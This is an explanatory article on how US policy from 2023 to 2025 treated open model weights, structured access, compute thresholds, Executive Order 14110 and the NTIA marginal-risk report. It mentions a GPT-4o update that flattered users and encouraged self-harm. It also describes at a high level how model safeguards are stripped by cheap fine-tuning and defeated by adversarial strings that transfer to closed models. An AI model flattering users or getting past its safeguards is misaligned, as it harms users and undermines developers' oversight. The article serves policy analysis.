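# Open model weights and controlled access in government AI policy, 2023–2025

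## Model weights, ways of releasing them, and the idea of structured access

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training and that determine its output for any given input. The company that trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a paid service, in which case the model is called closed. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without asking. Weights published this way are called open weights. Between 2023 and 2025, authorities in Washington, Brussels and London all had to take a position on this choice. Officials worried that the largest models might soon help people break into computer systems or build biological weapons, and companies such as Meta and Mistral AI were publishing the weights of capable models. Their positions rested on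 a few technical facts about weights and on a debate among researchers that began before the lawmaking.

### What publishing the weights changes

Using a weights file requires a program, called inference code, that takes a prompt, runs it through the weights and returns an answer. The program is easy to write, and the hardware costs less than most people expect. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta published in July 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. The finished file is about 129 gigabytes and fits on two data-centre chips, and the hardware to run it rents for about $4 an hour.

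Anyone with a copy of the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of new examples. A law firm can use it to adapt a model to contracts, and a university can use it to improve a model's grasp of a language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. Researchers have tried to make models resist this, but according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the science by an international group of experts, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques. Other safeguards are separate filters that read prompts or outputs and block the bad ones, and a user with a private copy can leave them out. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the company Stability AI, could remove its filter by deleting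 one line of code.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing texts on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning that material than the usual methods did. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that another attempt at filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They expect enough fine-tuning to defeat any safeguard, so developers can aim only to make removing safeguards more tedious.

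Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. Users find prompts that produce forbidden answers, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. But the company can inspect the fine-tuning data, monitor what customers do and patch the problems it finds. Open weights also help attackers bypass the safeguards on closed models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used two open models to compute strings of characters that defeat refusals, then found that the strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

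When people run their own copy of a model, its developer cannot see how they use it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, noted in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that hospitals and banks value this privacy because they can use a model without sending their data to its developer. The same privacy prevents the developer from detecting criminal use.

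Nobody can recall model weights once they have been released. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can delete its copy, but other copies keep circulating. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party to receive complaints. Releasing a patch helps little, because a user who wants the ability it removes has good reason to keep the old version.

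Some of the resulting harm is well documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that thousands of open text models tuned to disable their safeguards are now in circulation. Governments worried most about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but in 2023 the argument over those risks was mainly about models that did not exist yet.

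### Training compute

Using weights is cheap; making them is not. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which engineers write in FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard estimate needs only two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (in practice, the number of weights) and D the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The computer first multiplies every weight by some number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error, which takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs about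 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Running the finished model takes only the two forward operations per weight for each token. A 1,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, so the training run used as much computation as six billion such answers. When the weights are published, anyone who downloads them gets the result of that computation without repeating it.

Several laws set thresholds using this number because developers can calculate it before training starts. It is a rough measure of danger. The formula leaves out smaller parts of the computation, and for models that use only some of their weights on each token, it must count only the active ones. It also doesn't account for better methods. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that a model of GPT-3's quality cost at least $4.6 million to train in June 2020 and could in theory have cost $450,000 by September 2022.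 Over time, a fixed FLOP threshold catches weaker models or misses stronger ones.

### The range of release options

Most developers choose something between keeping a model secret and letting anyone download it for free. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the systems that developers announced from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, but the scheme is descriptive and people on both sides of the argument over open release use it.

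| Level | What outsiders get | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and chosen samples | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Larger versions, step by step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A programming interface on which to build applications, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
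| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

In a staged release, a developer releases a model in steps over time. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied misuse in between. Stability AI planned to offer a hosted version of Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Developers can also combine vetting with several levels of access, giving approved researchers either an interface or the weights themselves. A company can withdraw a researcher's account, but it cannot take back a file. In 2023 Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. Solaiman describes the levels of release as a gradient, which is accurate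 for research access, but a developer's control drops sharply between offering an interface and allowing downloads.

Open source means more than downloadable weights. In software, a 1998 definition of the term lets anyone read, use, change and pass on the code for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, asks developers of AI systems to share the weights, the training software and all the training data they legally can. Where they cannot share data, they must describe it well enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Most open-weight models fall far short of this. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade anyone to train other language models on its output. Seger and colleagues use "open-source" for any model with a freely available architecture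 and weights, whatever its licence, because a person planning an attack would ignore the licence. That usage is reasonable for a study of misuse but not for EU law, where the label decides who gets an exemption.

### Structured access

The theory behind the API level comes from Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) begins by observing that a model is both information that people can copy and share, and a tool that does work. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Laboratories that print DNA to order already do something similar when they screen each order and send the customer the DNA but keep the printer.

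Shevlane wanted to replace an older approach, in which developers published their work without the risky parts. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code that produces text. Users could not generate replies unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Partial secrecy works for facts, he argues, but not for instructions for making something, because they serve both good and bad ends and no partial version serves only the good ones. For the same reason, he does not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, including producing fake news, and OpenAI could not control what people did to them after release.

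Structured access gives the provider two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Some are technical, such as training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, but Shevlane emphasizes procedural ones. For example, a developer that does not want its model making medical diagnoses can refuse customers who want them, instead of removing medicine from the training data. OpenAI used this approach with GPT-3. It generally allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could also read the traffic, limit each customer's queries, cut off customers who broke the rules, and change the rules later. If a customer won approval for a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions and then quietly broadened it, OpenAI would be able to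 tell from the prompts.

Modification and reproduction controls stop users from avoiding these restrictions by making their own version of the model. The provider withholds the weights and training code and guards its servers against theft. It must also watch for model stealing, in which a customer collects many of the model's answers and trains a copy on them. Quotas slow this process. Shevlane also considers applying these controls to software on the user's own machine, with weights that stop working if altered or that require a secret key, but expects this to be difficult.

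Structured access limits outside scrutiny. Researchers who use a model through an interface see only its inputs and outputs, and often can't tell which model they are testing. Seger and colleagues mention a team that gave up comparing two OpenAI model families because it could not establish whether the underlying models were the same. Studying a model's internal workings requires nearly full access. Shevlane suggests that developers could run analysis programs that researchers send them, or open more of the model to people they trust, but in both cases the developer would still choose who examines its model.

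The other drawback of structured access is that it concentrates power, a problem to which Shevlane devotes a section. He argues that giving everyone a copy of a model lets each user do as they like but gives them no say over what others do. A collective say requires rules on access, which work only while somebody still controls access. Free tools also don't always favour the weak, since an employee cannot simply put the boss under AI surveillance. This is a good answer to the slogan that release democratises AI, but it is weaker on concentrated power itself, because it relies on governments or independent bodies to supervise the provider, and in 2022 Shevlane could only propose such supervision. He also grants that OpenAI's reasons for keeping GPT-3 behind an interface were partly commercial.

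### The 2023 case for holding some models back

Seger and more than twenty co-authors, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, applied this thinking to the open-source dispute. They say that openness has done more good than harm so far and that existing models are probably not too dangerous to publish. But they think some models in the near future may be, and that developers should hold those back, at least at first.

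Most of the case rests on the balance between attack and defence. In ordinary software, publishing code tends to help defenders, because attackers would find many of the flaws anyway and a patch usually fixes the problem and installs automatically. With a large AI model, developers often cannot locate the cause of a fault, their fixes are partial, and many users will never install them. The paper rightly calls its conclusion tentative, since it compares the two technologies factor by factor and does not measure harm. Even if the conclusion is right, it shows only that publishing AI models favours attackers more than publishing software does, not that the losses exceed the gains.

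The paper then considers what people want from openness and whether they could get it in other ways. For outside testing, it suggests independent audits, paid attempts to break the model, and staged release behind an interface. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, open release would probably go badly, because users could remove them. The paper also suggests rewarding members of the public who report failures, though OpenAI's trial of this with ChatGPT drew over 1,500 submissions and found little that its own testers had missed. For research, it proposes interfaces with wider permissions, or downloads for identified recipients with a distinct fingerprint in each copy.

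They concede that open release has no good substitute for some purposes. Building new applications benefits most from free access, and some safety research needs the weights. They are less convinced that open release spreads power, because few organisations can pay the $10 million to $100 million that training a leading model then cost, and a company that gives its model away gets outsiders' improvements for free. They think citizens' assemblies and regulation would do more to spread power. They ask governments to enforce risk assessment where the stakes are high enough, through liability, testing before release or licences, and they warn that companies may use safety as a pretext for hindering competitors.

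### Four views of release risk

Officials who took up this debate drew on four views of it, often in the same document.

Under the irreversibility argument, release needs special caution because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) supports this view, even though it was written for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights, as well as for the safety organisation Concordia AI. It concludes that the capability levels that trigger concern should be lower for open models. However, the irreversibility argument includes no estimate of how likely harm is, and permanence makes a release worse only if the release is harmful.

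People who reason from marginal risk first want to estimate what open weights add to what a malicious person could already do with a search engine, a closed model or weights already in circulation. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for this comparison and finds existing research too limited to settle it for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The Commerce Department then adopted marginal risk as its test. Both views can be true, but they lead to different decisions while the evidence is missing. NTIA observed that proof of a model's danger might emerge only after its release.

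A third view treats openness as a public good, so keeping a model closed has drawbacks of its own. Outsiders can check a company's claims about an open model, small firms can compete with large ones, and people can run the model without a reliable internet connection. Tse and colleagues describe these benefits at length but add that the benefits do not settle whether any particular model should be published.

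The last view judges release by its effect on one's own country, and it can support either publishing or withholding weights. Publishing them gives a rival the results of an expensive training run, but withholding them leaves the rest of the world to build on the rival's models instead. NTIA listed geopolitical risks and geopolitical benefits under separate headings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also considered the spread of weights across borders and concluded that states share an interest in managing the risks of open weights.

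## The 2023 US executive order: reporting on weights, no limit on release

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a wide-ranging order on AI with two sections that dealt directly with model weights. Section 4.2 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans, their test results and the security of their weights. Section 4.6 ordered a study of models whose weights anyone could download. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. For section 4.2 Biden relied on a power to collect information, which partly explains why the order put no limit on release.

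### Which models counted

Both sections concern the "dual-use foundation model", which section 3(k) defines by five conditions. Four of them describe a type of system. The model must be trained on broad data, which excludes a system trained only on X-rays. It must generally use self-supervision, meaning that it learns by predicting parts of its own data, such as the next word in a sentence, without people labelling the examples. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters and apply across a wide range of contexts. The largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, met all four conditions, but the version with 7 billion was too small, and any model of that size fell outside the definition regardless of its capabilities.

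The remaining condition is about danger. The model must perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone must be able to modify it easily so that it does. The drafters gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
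- evading human control through deception

The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" gave no test for a "high" level of performance or a "serious" risk, so a developer could not tell from the definition alone whether it covered a given model.

A model met the definition in section 3(k) even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using its dangerous abilities. The rule made sense for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, but it applied equally to closed models. A company that kept its weights private and vetted its customers had the same status under the definition as one that planned to publish its weights.

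### The compute thresholds

Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for the models that developers had to report, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. By the usual estimate, a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens comes out just above the line:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

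A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens falls short by a factor of about 120.

For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the gap, but presumably the drafters thought that such models needed less computation to become dangerous. These models fit the definition badly, since a system that has learned mostly from DNA is not obviously applicable "across a wide range of contexts". The interim threshold applied to "any model" above the number, so it was unclear whether a model also had to meet the definition.

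Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, with fast connections between the machines. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they achieve only part of the theoretical speed.

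### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. The act allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. Biden gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from every company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed that it intended to.

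Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and who possessed the weights, and how they secured the weights physically and digitally. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and describe what they had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, was assigned to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim duty covered only tests that "the company has conducted". A company that had never tested for biological risks therefore had no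 results to report on them, and section 4.2 did not expressly require it to run such tests.

The question about possession makes most sense for a closed model, whose secret weights a foreign intelligence service might steal. Once a developer posts the weights online, it does not know who has them, and guarding its own copy achieves little. The drafters were thinking about theft, and they did not explain what a company should report after releasing the weights.

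### Section 4.6 and "widely available" weights

Biden ordered only a consultation and a report on the publication of weights. Section 4.6 of the order opens by stating that widely available weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". It gives an example only of the risks, the removal of safeguards.

The executive order uses the term "widely available" instead of "open source", which kept it out of the dispute over licences. It gives posting weights on the internet as only one example of wide availability, so weights that had leaked and spread could also count.

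The Commerce Department had 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult companies, academics, civil society and others and send the president a report with policy and regulatory recommendations. The consultation had to cover the risks of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, as well as the benefits to research, including AI safety research. It also had to cover voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing those risks and benefits. Section 4.6 contains no method for weighing the risks against the benefits, and it mentions neither irreversibility nor marginal risk. Biden left the choice of method to the department, whose agency NTIA wrote the report.

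Section 4.4 went slightly further by raising the possibility of controlling publication, though the White House again asked only for advice. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess which models might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of those models.

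### What a company planning to publish had to do

Suppose an American company planned in early 2024 to train a model of one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens and post the weights on Hugging Face. It would have had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run and its security, report who held the finished weights and how they were protected, and submit its red-team results. The order required no licence, waiting period or official approval before release. If the company's testers had found that the model could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, the company would have had to report the finding, but the order would not have stopped it from publishing the weights.

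Officials who read such a report could have tried to talk the company out of releasing the weights, or looked for another law to use. Early warning matters more for open weights than for closed ones because the only time to act is before release. But a warning helps only if it arrives in time and someone has the power to act on it, and the order gave no one that power.

Section 4.2(c) of the order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The rules would not have covered a foreigner who downloaded a finished American model of the same size.

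### The survey and the proposed rule

Commerce met its deadline on 26 January 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. BIS then proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, which the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, published on 11 September.

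Under the draft, a company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large enough cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions about training, weights, security and red-teaming, which the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS proposed raising the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left biological models to a separate survey.

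A company would have to give notice when it trained a model or acquired a cluster, but not when it published weights. Someone who downloaded a model and fine-tuned it on modest hardware would not have to report anything either, because their training run would be far too small. A company would receive questions on the same topics whether or not it planned to publish, and it could publish before answering them.

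Because the Defense Production Act is about supply, BIS justified the reporting requirements mainly by arguing that the armed forces and their contractors would need these models. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies were building them, whether the models worked reliably and whether an enemy could disable them. BIS put last the danger that hostile states or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons. The Act was an awkward basis for safety oversight, but using it meant the administration did not have to wait for Congress. The Act also forbids officials to publish business information from such surveys unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence, so outsiders could not have used the reports to judge the risk of a coming release.

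The rule would have affected few companies. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and it put the total burden on all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. It also said the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so almost a year after the order, few if any of the open-weight models in circulation can have been large enough to require reporting.

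### Voluntary testing before release

The government also sought to test models itself, by agreement with their developers. After the order, the administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to study the risks of advanced models. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that they were not legally binding.

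Both companies offered their leading models through services they controlled, so they could still act on a problem the institute found after launch. Meta, whose Llama models were the best-known American open weights, was not part of these agreements, although testing before release matters more for open-weight models.

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024), which section 4.8 of the order had called for, formally made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for testing. The institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and harmful actions a model takes on its own. If officials concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety,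 the institute would send the developer the finding and any recommendations, but it had no authority to delay a release.

The memorandum's plans for nuclear-risk testing cover open-weight models as well as proprietary and government ones. The Department of Energy was to find ways to move these models quickly and securely into its test facilities, and to test them both as they stood and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might make them more capable. Testing modified versions is the right approach for open weights, because a malicious user could make similar changes after downloading them. The National Science Foundation was to bring universities and journals together to write voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models.

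The administration was firmer about foreign acquisition. The memorandum warned of rival states obtaining technical artifacts that would make powerful AI much cheaper to recreate or use, a description that fits model weights well. It directed the committee that reviews foreign investment to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to such artifacts, though American companies could still release their weights publicly for free.

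### Revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda and gives no reason specific to AI. It also started a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda. Three days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. It required officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy, which came to favour open weights. The rules on foreign cloud customers had a separate legal basis, a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a letter to Congress that March, confirmed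 that this emergency remained in effect.

By the time the order was revoked, the reporting duty had reached companies only through the January 2024 survey. Quarterly reporting was still only planned in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an AI policy database. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were in place but imposed no legal duty. The October memorandum's fixed deadlines for safety testing all fell after Biden had left office.

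## The 2024 Commerce Department report: judging open weights by marginal risk

In July 2024 NTIA published the report on widely available weights that section 4.6 of Biden's order had requested. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, and it advised the government to keep monitoring them. It reached this position by assessing the marginal risks and marginal benefits of open weights.

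### The consultation

NTIA published nine questions for public comment, most of them in several parts, in the Federal Register on 26 February 2024 under the title *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Replies were due by 27 March. The agency asked how many people must hold a file before it counts as widely available (it suggested 10,000 or a million as possible answers), how long open models take to match closed ones, whether anyone can regain control of weights already released, and whether hosting sites should carry models that fail safety standards. It also asked respondents to compare the risks of published weights with those of private weights and of other software and sources of information, the comparison on which its report would rest.

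NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. Most respondents who discussed the method supported it, and Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, all asked the agency to focus on marginal risk. Some respondents stood to benefit, because requiring proof of added harm when little exists favors companies that publish or host open models. Databricks, a software company that publishes open models, wrote that the benefits of open weights substantially outweighed the marginal risks "even at the frontier level". GitHub, the code-hosting site, said the evidence didn't support restrictions.

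The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also endorsed the test but was more worried about the result. It cited Evo, a model trained on DNA. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Those viruses are not known to cause disease, so the example shows only that outsiders can add abilities that a developer left out.

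OpenAI and Microsoft had caught state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and cut off their access. OpenAI argued that it could not have done this if the weights had been public. NTIA accepted the point but noted that the hackers had used closed models even though open ones were available.

Researchers who build or host open models stressed that outsiders learn from them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, cited a Google study of how language models memorise their training data. The researchers had written that they could not have done the work without EleutherAI's public dataset and models. Hugging Face said scientists must share models for others to check their findings. Google, which keeps its strongest models closed, told NTIA that a range of openly available models helps safety research. RAND, a policy research organisation, agreed that more people examining models would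 find more flaws, but said structured access could provide many of the same benefits at lower risk. It also warned that controls would have to account for which foreign developers could build equally capable models.

Estimates of how far open models lagged behind closed ones varied widely. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the gap at about 18 months, and the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI said open models had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only eight to ten months to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said no general estimate was possible. EleutherAI said the gap depended mostly on funding, which a handful of rich backers could withdraw at any time.

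### Where the test came from

A December 2023 policy brief by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University had already urged officials to compare open models with closed models and older technologies. In March 2024, while the consultation was still open, Kapoor and colleagues turned that advice into a procedure for assessing misuse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness convened by Columbia University and Mozilla, lists the procedure's six steps. Fake sexual images of real people illustrate the steps well because NTIA collected facts relevant to nearly all of them.

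1. Specify the threat. A teenager wants to make a realistic nude image of a classmate who has never shared one.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models. The teenager would need considerable skill with photo-editing software and a lot of time.
3. Assess the defences that already exist. Online platforms can take images down, and police can investigate.
4. Show what open weights add. The teenager can fine-tune an open image model on a few ordinary photographs, or use an app that somebody else has built on one, at little or no cost. The provider of a closed model could block the request.
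5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. The volume of images can overwhelm both the platforms' safety teams and the police.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Reporting of such abuse is unreliable, so nobody can measure the increase precisely.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on misuse and found that much of the disagreement arose because researchers had examined different steps under different assumptions. For instance, a test can show that a model can describe a pathogen without establishing whether a library already offers the same description or whether a DNA supplier would refuse the order, so people who accept the result can still disagree about the danger.

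### The three conditions

NTIA turned the idea into three conditions that a risk or benefit had to meet to count as marginal:

- It must be larger for models with published weights than for similar models without them.
- It must be larger for dual-use foundation models than for non-AI technology, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
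- It must come from models whose weights developers will publish in future, over and above the models already published.

The agency said that comparing a model with weights already in circulation matters most when officials are considering restrictions. Restrictions work best on unreleased models, so officials need to know how much risk the next model would add.

These conditions leave out part of Kapoor and colleagues' framework, which has separate steps for existing defences and for the difficulty of building new ones. The three conditions compare only the size of the risks. NTIA discusses defences elsewhere, for example when it says that platforms affect how far fake images spread. It also applies the same comparison to benefits, so an advantage that people could get equally well from a closed model doesn't count in favour of open weights.

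Read strictly, NTIA's condition about models outside the definition would exclude the clearest harm it found, the use of open image models to make child sexual abuse material. One of those models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, far too few for the order's definition, and NTIA knew of no open text-to-image model with more than 10 billion. The agency included the harm anyway, explaining that it was extrapolating from smaller models. That was sensible, but it shows that the order's size limit fitted the problem badly.

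### Weapons

NTIA distinguished chatbots, which mostly pass on existing knowledge, from biological design tools such as Evo, which can produce new information. Safeguards on a chatbot with open weights were a small obstacle, because stripping the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 cost less than $200. But a would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and the agency thought design information might not be the biggest barrier.

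The report's firmest statement on the subject is "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks". Uplift here means the extra ability a person gains from a tool, beyond what information on the Internet provides. The statement's endnote cites no experiment and gives only a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold. On the same page, NTIA writes that it "remains unclear" how the weapons information from open models compares with what people can find through search engines. If that was unclear, the agency could not have known that there was no uplift.

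Two experiments from early 2024 offered better evidence. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which NTIA cites for other points, teams of three people planned a biological attack. The main comparison had four scenarios, each given to three teams. For each scenario, one team had only the Internet, and each of the others also had one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Experts then scored the plans on a nine-point scale for biological and operational feasibility, and there was no statistically significant difference between the groups. With only twelve teams, the study could have detected only a large effect.

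OpenAI ran a bigger experiment, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the Internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered questions about each stage of making and releasing a biological weapon, and graders marked the answers out of ten.

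| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant. But all four were positive, and a gain of almost a full point for trained biologists might matter if it were real. The two studies made it unlikely that the models of the time gave attackers a dramatic advantage, but they did not rule out a smaller one. Both measured planning and knowledge, not laboratory work, and neither was designed to compare open models with closed ones, so they could not determine the marginal risk of publishing weights.

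### Cyberattacks and loss of control

NTIA expected open models to add most to near-term cyberattack risk through phishing and other deception, because a model can write convincing messages in bulk. It cited a report that criminals had used Llama 2 to try to steal employees' login details. It also cited Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which thought that any near-term help in finding and exploiting software flaws would go mainly to already capable attackers. Hackers can download free attack tools such as Metasploit, so they might not bother to rebuild their methods around a language model.

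Defenders also use open models, for instance to detect threats on networks whose data they want to keep private. The same model can find a software flaw for an attacker or for the person who would fix it. NTIA had no measurement of whether attackers or defenders gain more, and it called the marginal risk unclear.

The agency declined to assess one of the dangers named in the order, that a model could evade human control. AI agents in mid-2024 could not reliably carry out complex tasks on their own, and the agency thought the research was at too early a stage for a useful judgement. However, it noted that people with the weights could run a model with more permissions than its developer intended.

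### Harm to people and public debate

NTIA was most certain about the risk from sexual images. It found that open models increase the marginal risk of both child sexual abuse material and fake nudes of adults, compared with both closed models and older technology. Before these models, synthetic child abuse images were mostly cartoon-like. Users could now make realistic ones in large numbers, and the authorities were not equipped to handle the reports. The agency acknowledged that closed models can also produce fake sexual images, as one did with those of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

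NTIA reached a weaker finding on political fakes, concluding that current open models might not make the problem much worse, though future ones could. In January 2024, automated phone calls imitating President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The imitation came from a proprietary tool, so withholding open weights would not have prevented it. NTIA also reported that researchers disagreed about disinformation. Some expected propaganda to become cheaper and better targeted, while others argued that writing false stories was never the hard part and that a campaign's success depends on reaching an audience.

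Discrimination is one example of why the agency found it hard to weigh the risks of open weights against the benefits. A company can remove a model's protections against biased answers and then use the model to help decide who gets a loan. But outside researchers can test an open model for bias much more thoroughly than one they can reach only through an interface. NTIA could not say which effect was larger.

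### Rivals, allies and markets

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to slow the development of military AI in rival countries. Published weights weaken that policy, because a rival can use the finished model without buying the chips needed to train it. The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build their own models of similar quality. A military could also run an open model where network connections are poor.

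The same ease of copying also had benefits, because companies and governments abroad have less reason to build their own models or adopt a rival's if American ones are free to use. The agency listed South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland among the economies that actively supported open models, and thought cooperation on them could strengthen alliances. It did not know how much open weights contributed to foreign military research, so it could not weigh that risk against these benefits.

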